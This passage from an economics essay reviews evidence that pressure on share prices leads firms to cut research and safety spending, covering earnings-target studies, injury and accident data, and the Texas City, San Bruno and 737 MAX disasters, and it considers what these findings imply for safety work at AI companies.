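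The researchers compared companies by how much of their stock the implicated funds held, using data on 81,574 company-quarters from three years before the scandal broke to three years after. They counted how often a company both cut its research spending from the previous quarter and met analysts' forecast of its earnings per share or beat it by no more than one cent. Cutting research to reach a target is a form of *real earnings management*, which means changing operations to reach a reported figure.

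On average this happened in 11.2% of company-quarters. It was 24.9 percentage points more likely where the implicated funds' stake was at or above the median for the companies they owned, an increase more than twice the average rate. The estimate compares each company with itself over time and allows for events that affected all companies in the same quarter. The exposed companies did not use accounting adjustments more to reach their targets, which suggests that they were changing their operations rather than just their books.

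Investors seem to have welcomed the cuts. Among companies with a large exposure, those that reached their target by cutting research returned 0.9% more over the three days around the announcement, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the earnings surprise. Less exposed companies got no such benefit. The researchers argued that this result distinguishes signalling from jamming. If investors expect myopic cuts and correct for them, as in Stein's model, the earnings surprise should account for the whole price reaction. An additional reaction suggests that investors learned something from the cut itself.

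The strongest firms have less need to make this sacrifice, because if their earnings are already high, investors will conclude that they are healthy even if they cut nothing. Economists call this counter-signalling. Among the exposed companies, those that just reached the forecast tended to make deeper research cuts, as the theory predicts. Those that beat it by more than three cents tended to cut less.

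Research spending also recovered. For two quarters, the companies that had cut research to reach their targets spent less on it, relative to their size, than exposed companies that had missed their forecasts. Over the next ten quarters, they caught up and then spent more. The cuts look more like a temporary sacrifice by healthy firms than the start of a decline.

The case for signalling still has some weak points. In the formal model, investors see only total earnings, so they could not react separately to a research cut, but the three-day test is meant to detect that reaction. The better long-run returns are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they were measured against companies that had missed their forecasts, and reaching a forecast may itself be a sign of a healthier business. And if investors had fully understood the signal, they would have priced it in at once, leaving little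 reason for the advantage in returns to last two years.

Myopia probably contributed to the cuts as well. In 2004 US regulators made mutual funds report their holdings every quarter instead of twice a year, and earlier research had linked the change to myopic investment. Aghamolla and colleagues found that companies with more of their stock held by the affected funds were more likely to reach their targets by cutting research. The effect of the scandal was stronger at these companies, which fits the model's prediction that more weight on the stock price encourages signalling too. A company could therefore use the same cut both to jam and to signal.

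If an AI company cut hidden safety work after its share price fell, investors might correctly conclude that its business was sound, but they would learn little about whether the work it cut mattered.

### What the models predict for safety work

None of these economists set out to explain safety spending, but their models predict that managers who care a lot about today's share price would do too little safety work that is slow or that outsiders can't check, such as looking for faults nobody has yet described. They would do too much that outsiders can easily see, such as making announcements, naming new teams and publishing favourable test scores.

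A large and verifiable safety budget is the visible activity that best fits Bebchuk and Stole's argument. A mediocre firm may hesitate to copy it because it is expensive and worth more to a firm with a capable team. The extra money also buys some real safety, even if it would do more good elsewhere.

Making a safety announcement or renaming an existing group of researchers costs almost nothing. Careless firms can do both as easily as careful ones, so investors should learn little from either. Firms may keep doing them anyway, because once everyone expects regular safety announcements, a firm that stops making them seems to have stopped caring. Managers in Stein's model face a similar trap, since one who stops inflating earnings appears to be in trouble.

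Test scores can distort a company's work. A company can raise its score by making its product safer or by preparing specifically for the test, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it did. The researcher in the earlier example moved 12 hours a week to testing because of a bonus, with no wish to deceive anyone. A company has a similar reason to shift its effort when customers or investors reward good scores.

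This argument assumes that somebody who matters to the company values safety. If investors regard safety spending as a pure cost, a manager might cut the visible work first and tell them about the cuts. A company might also keep quiet about good safety research if publishing it would reveal how dangerous its products are. "Too much" here means more than is good for the firm's owners. If most of the harm would fall on other people, a firm could spend too much on visible safety by that standard and still spend less than society would want.

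The prediction is about the balance between visible and hidden work, so a growing number of announcements would not confirm it, because the company might be doing more safety work of every kind. A better test would use internal records to compare spending on published and unpublished safety work before and after managers began to care more about the current share price, for instance because they were about to sell shares. The proportion spent on unpublished work should fall. If it stayed the same or grew, and the quality of the work held up, that would be evidence against the prediction. Finding the same imbalance at similar firms whose managers had no reason to care about the current price would also count against it, since the imbalance there would need another explanation.

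Outsiders could check whether companies are preparing for safety tests at the expense of safety, even without access to their accounts. They could compare a model's results on well-known safety tests with its results on tests the company has not seen, which measure the same abilities at similar difficulty. If companies are preparing for the tests in this way, their models should do noticeably worse on the new ones, and the gap should be wider at companies under more pressure from investors. If models did equally well on both, there would be little reason to think this was happening.

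## Do managers cut research and other hidden investment to meet earnings targets?

Many executives say they would. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviews with 20 more. To reach an earnings target, 80% of those surveyed said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even at a small cost in value. They were much less willing to say they would adjust the accounts. One executive explained that auditors can question a firm's accounting policies but cannot easily challenge an ordinary operating decision.

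The researchers also asked executives about a project that would return 16% at a firm whose capital costs 12%. The project would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expected $1.90. If the firm could still report $1.90 with the project, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. The chance fell to 59% if the project would lower earnings from $1.90 to $1.80, and to about 52% if the firm was going to miss the forecast by 50 cents anyway.

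The last answer surprised Graham and colleagues, who had expected managers to be more willing to invest once the target was out of reach. It makes more sense in Stein's model, where investors treat every cent of earnings as information about the firm's future, whether or not the firm reaches a target. But the drop from 80% to 59% suggests that targets matter too.

Executives told the researchers that investors expect most firms to be able to "find the money" to reach a target, and therefore conclude that a firm that misses by a cent or two has hidden problems. One compared a missed target to a cockroach, because anyone who sees one assumes there are hundreds behind the walls. The manager in Stein's model would face the same suspicion if she stopped inflating her earnings.

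Only about 10% of the people approached took part, and what executives say about a hypothetical project may differ from what they do. They have little reason to exaggerate such conduct, though, and Graham and colleagues thought their figures might be a lower bound. The 80% figure also doesn't show whether the spending was worthwhile. The answers about delaying a project are better evidence of myopia because that question specified a loss of value.

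### Suspicious patterns around earnings targets

If managers act as they say, an unusual number of firms should report profits just above analysts' forecasts, and those firms should have held back on research. Accounting researchers have looked for these patterns for decades. Baber, Fairfield and Haggard (1991) studied how concern about reported income affects research spending, and Bushee (1998) and others presented evidence that firms make cuts to reach earnings targets. Roychowdhury (2006) studied other kinds of real earnings management, including overproduction and price discounts that bring sales forward. Overproduction spreads a factory's fixed costs over more units, and the share assigned to unsold units moves into a later year's accounts.

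Terry made a similar comparison using about 11,000 company-years from 1990 to 2018. The sample included roughly 1,500 firms, mostly large, that together did about half of all US corporate research in 2018. The table compares firms that just met the forecast with firms that just missed it.

| Outcome | Firms that just met the forecast |
|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | 4.4 points lower |
| Growth in selling, general and administrative spending | 3.5 points lower |
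| Growth in capital spending | 2.0 points lower (could be chance) |
| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23 points lower |
| Pay of top executives | 3.6% higher |
| Chance that a top executive leaves within a year | 2.8 points lower |

Accounting rules may explain why research fell more clearly than capital spending. US firms must subtract research from profit at once, but they spread the cost of a factory over many years. A manager who needs profit this quarter can therefore raise it much more by cutting research than by cancelling a factory. The drop in patents suggests that firms did less research rather than just recording the expense elsewhere in their accounts.

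Terry was careful not to call any of this causal. Whether a firm lands just above a forecast depends partly on what its manager did during the year. If a manager cancels research because it has failed, for example, the firm's profit rises and may exceed the forecast even if the manager never thought about the forecast. Firms just above and just below the forecast may also differ in other ways. In Terry's model, stronger firms are more likely to land just above because their larger research budgets give them more room to cut.

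### Buybacks that rescue a forecast

A better comparison would sort firms by where they stood before their managers interfered, and share buybacks make this possible. Earnings per share are a firm's profit divided by its number of shares, so a firm about to miss a forecast can reach it by buying back some of its shares. *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2015) gives the example of a firm with a billion shares that is about to report $2.99 a share when analysts expect $3.00. If it spends $600 million buying shares at $60 each, 990 million remain. Profit falls by about $5 million because the firm loses interest on its cash, but earnings per share rise to $3.01.

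The researchers had data on 385,488 company-quarters between 1988 and 2010. They worked out what each firm would have reported without a buyback, and compared firms that would have just missed the forecast with firms that would have just beaten it. The two groups should be very similar, but firms heading for a narrow miss had about a 3.5% chance of making a buyback large enough to add a cent to earnings per share, compared with under 1.5% for firms heading for a narrow beat.

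Firms that bought back shares to meet earnings targets cut investment and employment. Over the next four quarters, the cuts came to about 10% of average capital spending, 5% of average employment and 3% of average research spending.

Almeida and colleagues checked whether some other difference between the two groups could have caused the cuts. They looked separately at firms that were short of cash, which can't afford large buybacks, and at firms that did not mention earnings per share in the documents they send to shareholders before a vote. Among both kinds of firms, a narrow miss led to few or no extra buybacks, and investment hardly changed. If some other difference had caused the cuts, it should have reduced investment at these firms too.

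The study removes much of the worry about sorting, but it tests something slightly different from Stein's model. These managers gave up investment to pay for buybacks that would raise earnings per share. A buyback is not an expense, so this differs from cutting research to raise profit. Firms also report their buybacks, so investors could work out the effect on earnings per share. The study is therefore good evidence that managers will sacrifice investment for a reported figure, but weaker evidence that they do so by hiding what they have done.

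It also found no harm to shareholders on average. Firms that used a buyback to beat the forecast had almost the same share price reaction as firms that beat it without one, and their later profitability was similar to that of firms that would have just beaten it anyway. The price reaction was 0.23% weaker for firms that cut investment or jobs in the same quarter, and these firms later performed worse. The researchers took this as a hint that some firms had given up valuable investments. But firms chose how to pay for their buybacks, and those that cut investment may have had other problems.

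### Chief executives who are about to sell

In Stein's model, a manager's temptation depends on λ, the fraction of her shares she is about to sell. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) measures something close to λ. Boards pay chief executives partly in shares and options that "vest", or become theirs to sell, several years later. Executives tend to sell when their equity vests. A one-standard-deviation increase in the equity vesting in a quarter goes with $140,000 of extra sales, 16% of the average.

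A chief executive who privately expects bad news may sell shares and cut investment for that same reason, so a link between share sales and investment cuts could be misleading. The study's use of vesting dates instead of sales avoids most of this problem because boards usually set those dates years in advance.

Chief executives with more equity about to vest invested less. When the amount about to vest was one standard deviation higher, annual growth in research plus net capital spending was lower by 0.2% of the firm's total assets, which is 11% of the average firm's ratio of investment to assets. In quarters when more equity was about to vest, firms were also more likely to announce that earnings would be better than expected, and chief executives' share sales were concentrated just after such announcements. Firms were also more likely to beat the earnings forecast by a small margin, though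 not by a large one.

Edmans and colleagues considered an innocent explanation, that boards might schedule vesting for quarters when they expect few good opportunities. Boards would have to predict those quarters several years ahead, and the result held when the researchers counted only equity granted at least two years earlier.

The other explanation is close to Jensen's view of the takeover debates, that attention to the share price makes managers cut waste. If so, an executive with shares to sell should presumably trim other costs too, but the vesting study found no change in operating expenses or the cost of goods relative to sales. The effect was generally weaker at firms with more large shareholders, who have reason to look past current earnings, and under younger chief executives, who have longer careers to protect. These patterns fit myopia, but the tests are indirect. Edmans acknowledged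 in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) that the study could not use later share returns to show whether the lost investments were worthwhile, because too many other decisions affect those returns.

A change in US accounting rules allowed a cleaner test. A standard adopted in 2004 required firms to count stock options as an expense, including unvested options they had already granted. Firms could avoid the expense on these older options by letting them vest early. Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 firms that did this. Chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78% at these firms, which left the executives much freer to sell.

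The rule applied to each firm from its first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. Firms whose years end between June and December therefore had to comply before those whose years end between January and May, and they were more likely to release their options in 2005 than in 2006. A firm's year-end has little to do with the quality of its projects, so Ladika and Sautner could compare otherwise similar firms whose chief executives became free to sell at different times.

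Early vesting led chief executives to cut research and capital spending by a total of $14 million at the median firm. Those whose horizons shortened most cut the most. Their firms soon reported higher earnings and beat forecasts more often. Over the next year, the chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

Of these studies, Ladika and Sautner's comes closest to randomly varying how much weight managers put on the stock price, although firms still chose whether to let the options vest early and only the timing was nearly random. Ladika and Sautner reached the same conclusion as Edmans and colleagues using a different method, so it is now hard to deny that chief executives who can soon sell their equity tend to invest less.

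### From firms near a target to the whole economy

These studies compare firms with one another, so they cannot show the total effect of the cuts on the economy. A firm that cuts its research budget may restore it the next year, or another firm may hire the researchers it let go. Terry built a model of the whole economy to estimate the total effect.

Managers in his model like research more than their owners do, because it brings them prestige and a larger firm to run. Boards respond by penalising managers whose profits fall short of analysts' forecasts. Each extra dollar of research makes a shortfall more likely, so the dollar effectively costs the manager

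1 − φ + θ × (increase in the chance of a shortfall)

Here φ is the private benefit a manager gets from a dollar of research, and θ is the penalty for missing the forecast. Terry estimated that φ is about 9 cents and that the last term, which comes from the penalty, averages 2.4 cents. Managers therefore act, on average, as if a dollar of research costs about 93 cents, compared with 91 cents if there were no penalty.

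Terry could not observe φ or θ, so he chose the values that made simulated firms most similar to 2,510 real firms between 2003 and 2018, based on 12 statistics about their sales, profits, research and forecast errors. The number of firms just above their forecasts was especially informative. Real firms were about 1.8 times as likely to beat the forecast narrowly as to miss it narrowly, and in the fitted model the ratio was about 2. Terry then removed the penalty from the model and calculated how the economy would grow without it.

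Growth rose from 2% a year to just under 2.05%. Over five years, the difference adds about 0.25% to output, and Terry valued the whole gain to households at about 1.1% of their consumption. That is similar to some estimates of the loss from inflation or business cycles. In a 2017 draft, Terry estimated the loss of growth at 0.1 percentage points a year, about twice as much. In alternative versions of the model in the published paper, the loss ranged from 0.018 to 0.06 points and was largest when he fitted the model to firms that do a lot of research.

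The model is necessary because the gap in research spending between firms just above and just below their forecasts is a poor guide to the total effect. The penalty for missing a forecast makes all managers more cautious about research, including those who end up below it, and comparing the two groups misses this shared effect. If managers knew less about how their profits would turn out, they would cut research more evenly as a precaution, and the gap would shrink even as the harm to growth increased.

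In Terry's model, managers do more research than owners would like even with the penalty for missing forecasts, and removing the penalty would reduce the average firm's value by about 1.25%. The economy would still gain, because other firms and consumers benefit from research they did not pay for. His estimate therefore does not measure what managerial myopia costs owners. Some individual cuts do hurt owners, because managers make them when profits happen to be near the forecast, not when the research looks unpromising. Boards accept these losses because the penalty saves owners more elsewhere.

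This conclusion depends on where the pressure comes from. Terry inferred how much managers like research by assuming that boards set the penalty to restrain them. If the pressure instead came from investors who cannot see what managers do, as in Stein's model, the same cluster of firms just above their forecasts could mean that owners are losing money. The cluster shows that pressure exists, but not whether managers would have done too much research or the right amount without the pressure.

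### Do the cuts do much harm?

A manager who needs to save money might cut her worst projects first, and then the firm would lose little. Terry tested this with a model in which managers know more than outsiders about how good their projects are. The estimated loss of growth fell by half, to 0.023 percentage points a year. Some loss remained because firms with good projects have larger research budgets, and so more to cut when profits are close to the forecast.

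Recent work on productivity also suggests that firms cut more than wasteful spending. Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, used census data on individual plants to study the incentive to buy back shares to reach an earnings forecast. They found that this incentive lowered productivity at both the plant and firm levels. Firms invested less in productivity-improving technology and divided resources among their plants less efficiently. Productivity should not have fallen if managers had dropped only their worst projects.

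Some of the same researchers found nearly the opposite for patents. In *Innovation under Pressure* (2024), Almeida, Fos and colleagues report that firms with an incentive to make such buybacks later produced patents that were more valuable and more often cited by later patents. The improvement came mainly from firms that already innovated efficiently and that reorganised their research without cutting it. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in patenting that Terry found, but Terry's comparison is weaker evidence of cause.

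The two buyback studies are easier to reconcile, because a firm can choose better research projects while neglecting its factories. The patent study is serious evidence against the view that pressure always damages long-term work. It is less reassuring about safety, because managers and investors can later use patents to judge whether a reorganisation worked, while averted harm leaves no comparable record.

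Evidence on shareholders' long-run losses is thinner. Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022) found such losses when managers were concerned about the current share price, but Aghamolla and colleagues described them as economically modest. Giannetti and Yu (2021) found settings where investors with short horizons helped firms adapt efficiently. Aghamolla and colleagues consider the debate over myopia unsettled because there is little well-identified evidence that it destroys a lot of value.

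Steven Kaplan, whose study of leveraged buyouts featured in the takeover debates, wrote about short-termism again in 2018, and Mark Roe of Harvard Law School published a book on it in 2022. Both doubt that it does great damage. Sceptics point out that total corporate research has grown despite decades of complaints about short-termism. If investors were depriving firms of long-term investment, one would expect some sign of it in the total.

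But research can grow and still be lower than it would have been without the pressure. A rough calculation from Terry's estimates suggests that the penalty for missing forecasts reduces average research spending by 4% or 5%. Nobody could spot a shortfall of that size in a total that rises for many other reasons. The sceptics' argument is stronger against the claim that short-termism has crippled corporate research, but none of these studies supports that claim.

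Strong evidence shows that managers invest less when they are about to sell shares or need to reach a forecast. The average effects are moderate, usually a few per cent of research spending and perhaps a tenth of total investment. It is still unclear whether shareholders lose much as a result.

### What a visible total can hide

Most of these studies measure spending that investors can see, at least as a total. Listed US firms report their research expense, so an investor who notices a cut can add it back to profit, but she usually cannot tell which projects the firm has cancelled. The database that Terry and many other researchers use also gives only the total.

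The studies are therefore closer to Bebchuk and Stole's case, in which investors see the spending but not its quality, than to Stein's model, in which they see none of the borrowing from future earnings, so they don't cleanly test Stein's model. In Bebchuk and Stole's case, managers who care about the share price should spend too much, but firms near their targets cut spending. This may be because investors focus on earnings per share and think less about how the firm reached the figure, or because they assume the cancelled projects were poor ones. Some may also take the cut as a sign of strength, as Aghamolla and colleagues argued. The evidence that price pressure reduces investment is better than the evidence that it does so through signal-jamming.

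A small cut in total research spending can hide a large cut to one part of it. Suppose a firm spends $1 billion on research, including $60 million on a safety team, and its manager needs to save $30 million to meet an earnings forecast. If she cuts every project by 3%, the safety team loses $1.8 million. If she takes the full $30 million from the safety team, it loses half its budget. Investors see total research spending fall by 3% either way. If cuts to other projects would delay a product investors are waiting for, she has a strong reason to take the money from safety.

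She could also leave the total unchanged and move $30 million from safety to product development. This would not help her reach this quarter's forecast, because both kinds of research count as expenses immediately. But it might bring forward next year's revenue, and a researcher who looked only at total research spending would find no cut.

Some evidence suggests that incentives change what firms invest in as well as how much. Meier, Schymik and colleagues studied the accounting reform that Ladika and Sautner used, which made it more expensive for firms to pay executives in shares and options. They found that productivity fell at affected firms. In the model they built to explain this, larger cash bonuses lead executives to favour short-lived projects that pay off quickly. Total investment drops immediately, but the damage from the poorer mix of projects builds up slowly and accounts for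 most of the long-run effect. These were ordinary capital projects, but a safety programme with distant benefits would be at a similar disadvantage.

Terry's figures for selling, general and administrative spending weakly support the same conclusion. This category mixes advertising with many other running costs, so investors can learn even less from it than from the research total about what a firm has given up. Its growth was lower by 24% of a standard deviation at firms with earnings just above the forecast, compared with 17.5% for research, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

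Safety work doesn't necessarily suffer most. Cutting a small team saves little money, and its members might resign and say why in public. Managers may also protect work that a regulator or a large customer requires. Still, one part of the research budget could be cut by far more than 3% when the total falls by 3%, or cut even when the total holds steady.

Budgets that separate safety from other research would show whether managers cut safety spending to meet earnings targets, but firms rarely publish them. Injury records can still show that safety has worsened, even when the spending cut that caused it can't be observed.

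## Does financial pressure make workplaces, aircraft and energy plants less safe?

Injuries are one of the few results of safety spending that outsiders can count. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) used injury records to look for hidden cuts in safety spending at firms that had narrowly met analysts' earnings forecasts. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, collected the records from individual sites such as factories and distribution centres. Caskey and Ozel matched the sites to the companies that owned them, then compared companies that had met the forecast or beaten it by no more than two cents a share with companies that had missed it or beaten it by more.

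According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, Caskey and Ozel used data on 868 firms and more than 35,000 site-years between 2002 and 2011. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 workers at firms that just met the forecast and 3.69 at the others. After adjusting for other differences between firms, they estimated that the rate was 5% to 15% higher at firms that just met the forecast. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), they put the difference at about 12%.

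Caskey and Ozel found signs of two causes. Firms do not publish what they spend on safety, so they looked at discretionary spending per employee, which includes training and supervision. Among firms that just met the forecast, unusual cuts in this spending went with more injuries. So did higher output per worker, which suggests that people were working faster or longer. Either could be a way of borrowing from future earnings in Stein's sense, because injuries push up wages and make recruiting harder, but only later.

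The comparison has the same weakness as Terry's comparison of research budgets, because whether a firm lands just above its forecast depends partly on what happened during the year. A rush of orders, for instance, could raise both profits and injuries without any cut in safety spending. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries at US metal mines rose substantially when world metal prices increased. But a rush of orders should also help firms beat their forecasts comfortably, and firms that did so had fewer injuries. Higher demand is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

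The UCLA article also describes a 2022 study in which US firms released 15% more toxins when they were close to their earnings forecasts than when they were far from them. Shareholders may gain from this if neighbours bear most of the harm from the pollution. Injuries are different because the firm bears at least some of their cost.

Attention from the stock market is sometimes associated with safer workplaces. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at firms that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak and few workers belong to unions. Analysts' forecasts put managers under pressure, but analysts also ask questions, and managers at firms with more coverage were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors.

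### Firms that are short of money

A firm may also neglect safety because it cannot easily raise cash, even if its managers don't care about this quarter's earnings. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied 43,721 site-years at 2,251 US firms between 2002 and 2009. They noted that companies generally do not track their safety spending, so even insiders may not know the total.

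Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a firm's debt relative to its assets was one standard deviation higher, its injury rate the next year was 5.6% higher. At a typical site with 1,000 workers, that would mean about two more injuries than the usual 41. Injuries that kept people off work rose by 6.5%. They compared each site with itself over time and found that past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. They did not consider this strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

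They also studied three events that raised or lowered some firms' cash. For each event, the table shows the implied drop in injuries from a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's yearly cash flow.

| Event | Firms affected | Implied fall in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax cut on profits brought home from abroad | Firms with foreign profits | 8.7% | Less certain when firms are compared within the same industry |
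| The 2007–2008 credit crisis | Firms with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Changes in oil prices | Other businesses owned by oil producers | 8.4% | Only 150 sites at 19 firms |

Each of these tests is open to doubt, but a firm's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the others, so all three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. The evidence that a shortage of cash leads to more injuries is fairly good, but it doesn't show that managers were trying to raise the share price. A firm that can't borrow may give up safety work it knows is worthwhile, even if its investors can see everything.

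Cohn and Wardlaw also found that firm value was 6.1% lower when the injury rate was one standard deviation higher. From this they estimated that each injury cost the firm about $99,000. They warned that the figure depends on many assumptions and that bad management could cause both injuries and low value. If the estimate is roughly right, owners as well as workers lose when a firm neglects safety.

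### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines have stronger reasons than most firms to avoid accidents, since passengers can switch to a competitor. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines were nevertheless less safe when they were short of money, using data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She related each year's accidents to the previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue), so the cost of those accidents could not have lowered the margin.

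An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The result was just short of statistical significance at the usual level, but the link was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. This is evidence against the explanation that some airlines are both more profitable and safer simply because they have good managers.

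The link was strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest. Her accident data were too sparse to establish that the groups differed, so she also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. Between 1981 and 1986, an extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. Airlines may differ in how honestly they report incidents, although Rose argued that underreporting by struggling airlines would hide the link rather than create it.

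Rose suggested that large airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, might inspect them more closely. If closer inspection is the reason, it kept their safety spending steady when profits fell. She could not tell which explanation was right.

A later study by Madsen covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and fits Caskey and Ozel's findings better. According to BYU, which publicised the study, accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. An accident was 7% less likely for each 10% that profits were above or below the target. An airline that is doing very badly should be especially dangerous by Rose's account but fairly safe by Madsen's. Managers with no hope of reaching a target have less reason to cut safety spending to meet it, but they may also have less money to spend.

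### Why competition did not make nuclear plants less safe

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, US utilities whose prices were set by regulators sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies, which sold the electricity on competitive markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with those that stayed with regulated utilities, before and after the sales. Safety had improved at the reactors that were sold, although critics had feared that the new owners would put profit ahead of safety.

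In Hausman's summary, these reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the sales also raised electricity output by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

Hausman's explanation was that a shutdown costs the owner revenue. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so on a competitive market it makes a large profit for every hour it operates. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes $30 on each megawatt-hour. It earns $720,000 a day, so a 30-day shutdown costs $21.6 million. A $1 million repair that lowers this year's chance of such a shutdown from 15% to 5% is worth $2.16 million this year alone, so even a manager who cared only about this year's profit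 would pay for it. (These figures are the author's illustration.)

Most of the repair's benefit shows up in the earnings that investors see, unlike the benefit of hidden spending in Stein's model. Regulated utilities had less to gain from the repair because regulators let them charge prices that covered their costs. But a manager who would pay for the repair would not have the same reason to pay for work that only made a meltdown less likely, because in nearly every year that work would reduce profit by its full cost.

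Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so Hausman had to assume that it rises and falls with smaller failures. Owners have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe because the law limits their liability. She thought her result depended on a strong regulator that could shut down an unsafe plant. She also thought it might not hold at a plant about to close for good, where the owner has few future profits to protect.

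The improvement is also in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research, and found a much smaller effect on initiating events. When they left out 2008 and 2009, they found no reliable effect. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The evidence that safety did not get worse at the reactors that were sold is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved.

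Another New England company had shown earlier that the risk of a costly shutdown does not always stop managers from cutting maintenance. In the mid-1980s, Northeast Utilities set out to be the region's cheapest supplier of electricity. Its executives, whose short-term pay depended on income, cut spending on operating and maintaining its nuclear plants for about a decade, despite growing resistance from employees and the public. The plants eventually suffered long shutdowns, but when equipment wears out slowly, managers can benefit from the savings for years first.

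### Texas City: good injury rates and a dangerous refinery

Statistics can show that financial pressure and accidents go together, and official inquiries can add what happened inside a firm. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit when a drum overfilled with flammable liquid, which shot out of a stack and exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports 15 deaths and 180 injuries. Everyone killed was in or near trailers, some only 121 feet from the drum.

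The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded that years of cost-cutting by BP and the previous owner, Amoco, had left the refinery "vulnerable to a catastrophe". According to CBS News, BP ordered a 25% budget cut soon after it acquired the refinery. The Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, told EHS Today that in 2004 executives challenged their refineries to cut another 25% for the following year. Cohn and Wardlaw write that the Board partly blamed the explosion on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

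Dittrick (2007), in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, reported that BP's own audits and investigations had already identified many of the problems. Merritt said that executives in London and at least one member of the executive board had received some of these audits. In a speech reported by Claims Journal (2007), she said that senior management and the board either had not received the information or had not acted on it. Investors had no access to the audits.

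Managers did watch the rate of personal injuries, such as falls and cuts. This rate looked good at Texas City, but it was a poor measure of *process safety*, the control of dangerous materials. A refinery can prevent minor injuries by handing out gloves and repairing handrails while its valves decay. BP's managers were in a similar position to the safety researcher who neglects unusual faults because her bonus depends on standard tests. The regulator, OSHA, made the same mistake. The Board found that OSHA had paid less attention to rare catastrophes because it focused on sites with high injury rates.

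The cuts lowered the refinery's reported costs, but the inquiry does not prove that executives made them to impress investors. Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* (2007) reported the Board's finding that executives had made major cuts without assessing the effect on safety. This could mean that they didn't know what they were giving up, whereas the manager in Stein's model knows exactly. BP also disputed parts of the report. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a budget target and a misleading safety measure allowed a dangerous refinery to look well run.

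### San Bruno: the money that a gas company did not spend

In September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) natural gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, and killed eight people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport and pipeline accidents, traced the explosion to a badly welded seam in a section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. The company's records wrongly described the pipe as seamless. Its inspection programme relied on a method that could not detect seam faults, which a high-pressure water test probably would have found.

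An audit for California's utility regulator then found that PG&E had for years spent less on its gas pipelines than it had forecast, while earning more than its authorised profit. Regulators had based the company's gas prices partly on that forecast. Under this kind of regulation, a company that spends less than expected can generally keep the difference until regulators next review its prices. The underspending therefore raised PG&E's profit, and shareholders could not easily tell whether the gain came from efficiency or from neglected pipes.

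PG&E's engineers could have discovered that their records were unreliable, and the state regulator could have checked both the inspections and the spending. The accident investigators criticised the regulator for missing the weaknesses in the company's programme. Customers paid for safety work but could not see whether the company did it.

The audit makes a financial motive plausible, but it cannot show that the missing money caused the explosion. PG&E believed this pipe had no seam, so a better-funded programme might still have tested other pipes first. The bad weld, and probably the incorrect record, predated the underspending by decades. The case is stronger evidence that a company could keep money meant for its pipelines than that its managers knowingly accepted the risk of an explosion.

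Safety also affected output differently at San Bruno than at the nuclear plants. A nuclear operator that prevents a malfunction can sell more electricity, but a gas company that tests a pipe with water interrupts supply because it has to empty the pipe first. A pipe with a hidden fault also carries as much gas as a sound one until it fails.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had fitted the model with larger engines, which changed how it handled, and had added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, which gave a false reading in both crashes. The software then pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to bring it back up.

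A 2020 investigation by a committee of the US House of Representatives described intense pressure on Boeing to keep up with Airbus, its main competitor, and to control the cost and schedule of its new model, the MAX. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to switch their pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised one large customer a discount on each aircraft if regulators required that training. Boeing neglected two safeguards, a second sensor to check the first and a proper explanation of the software to pilots.

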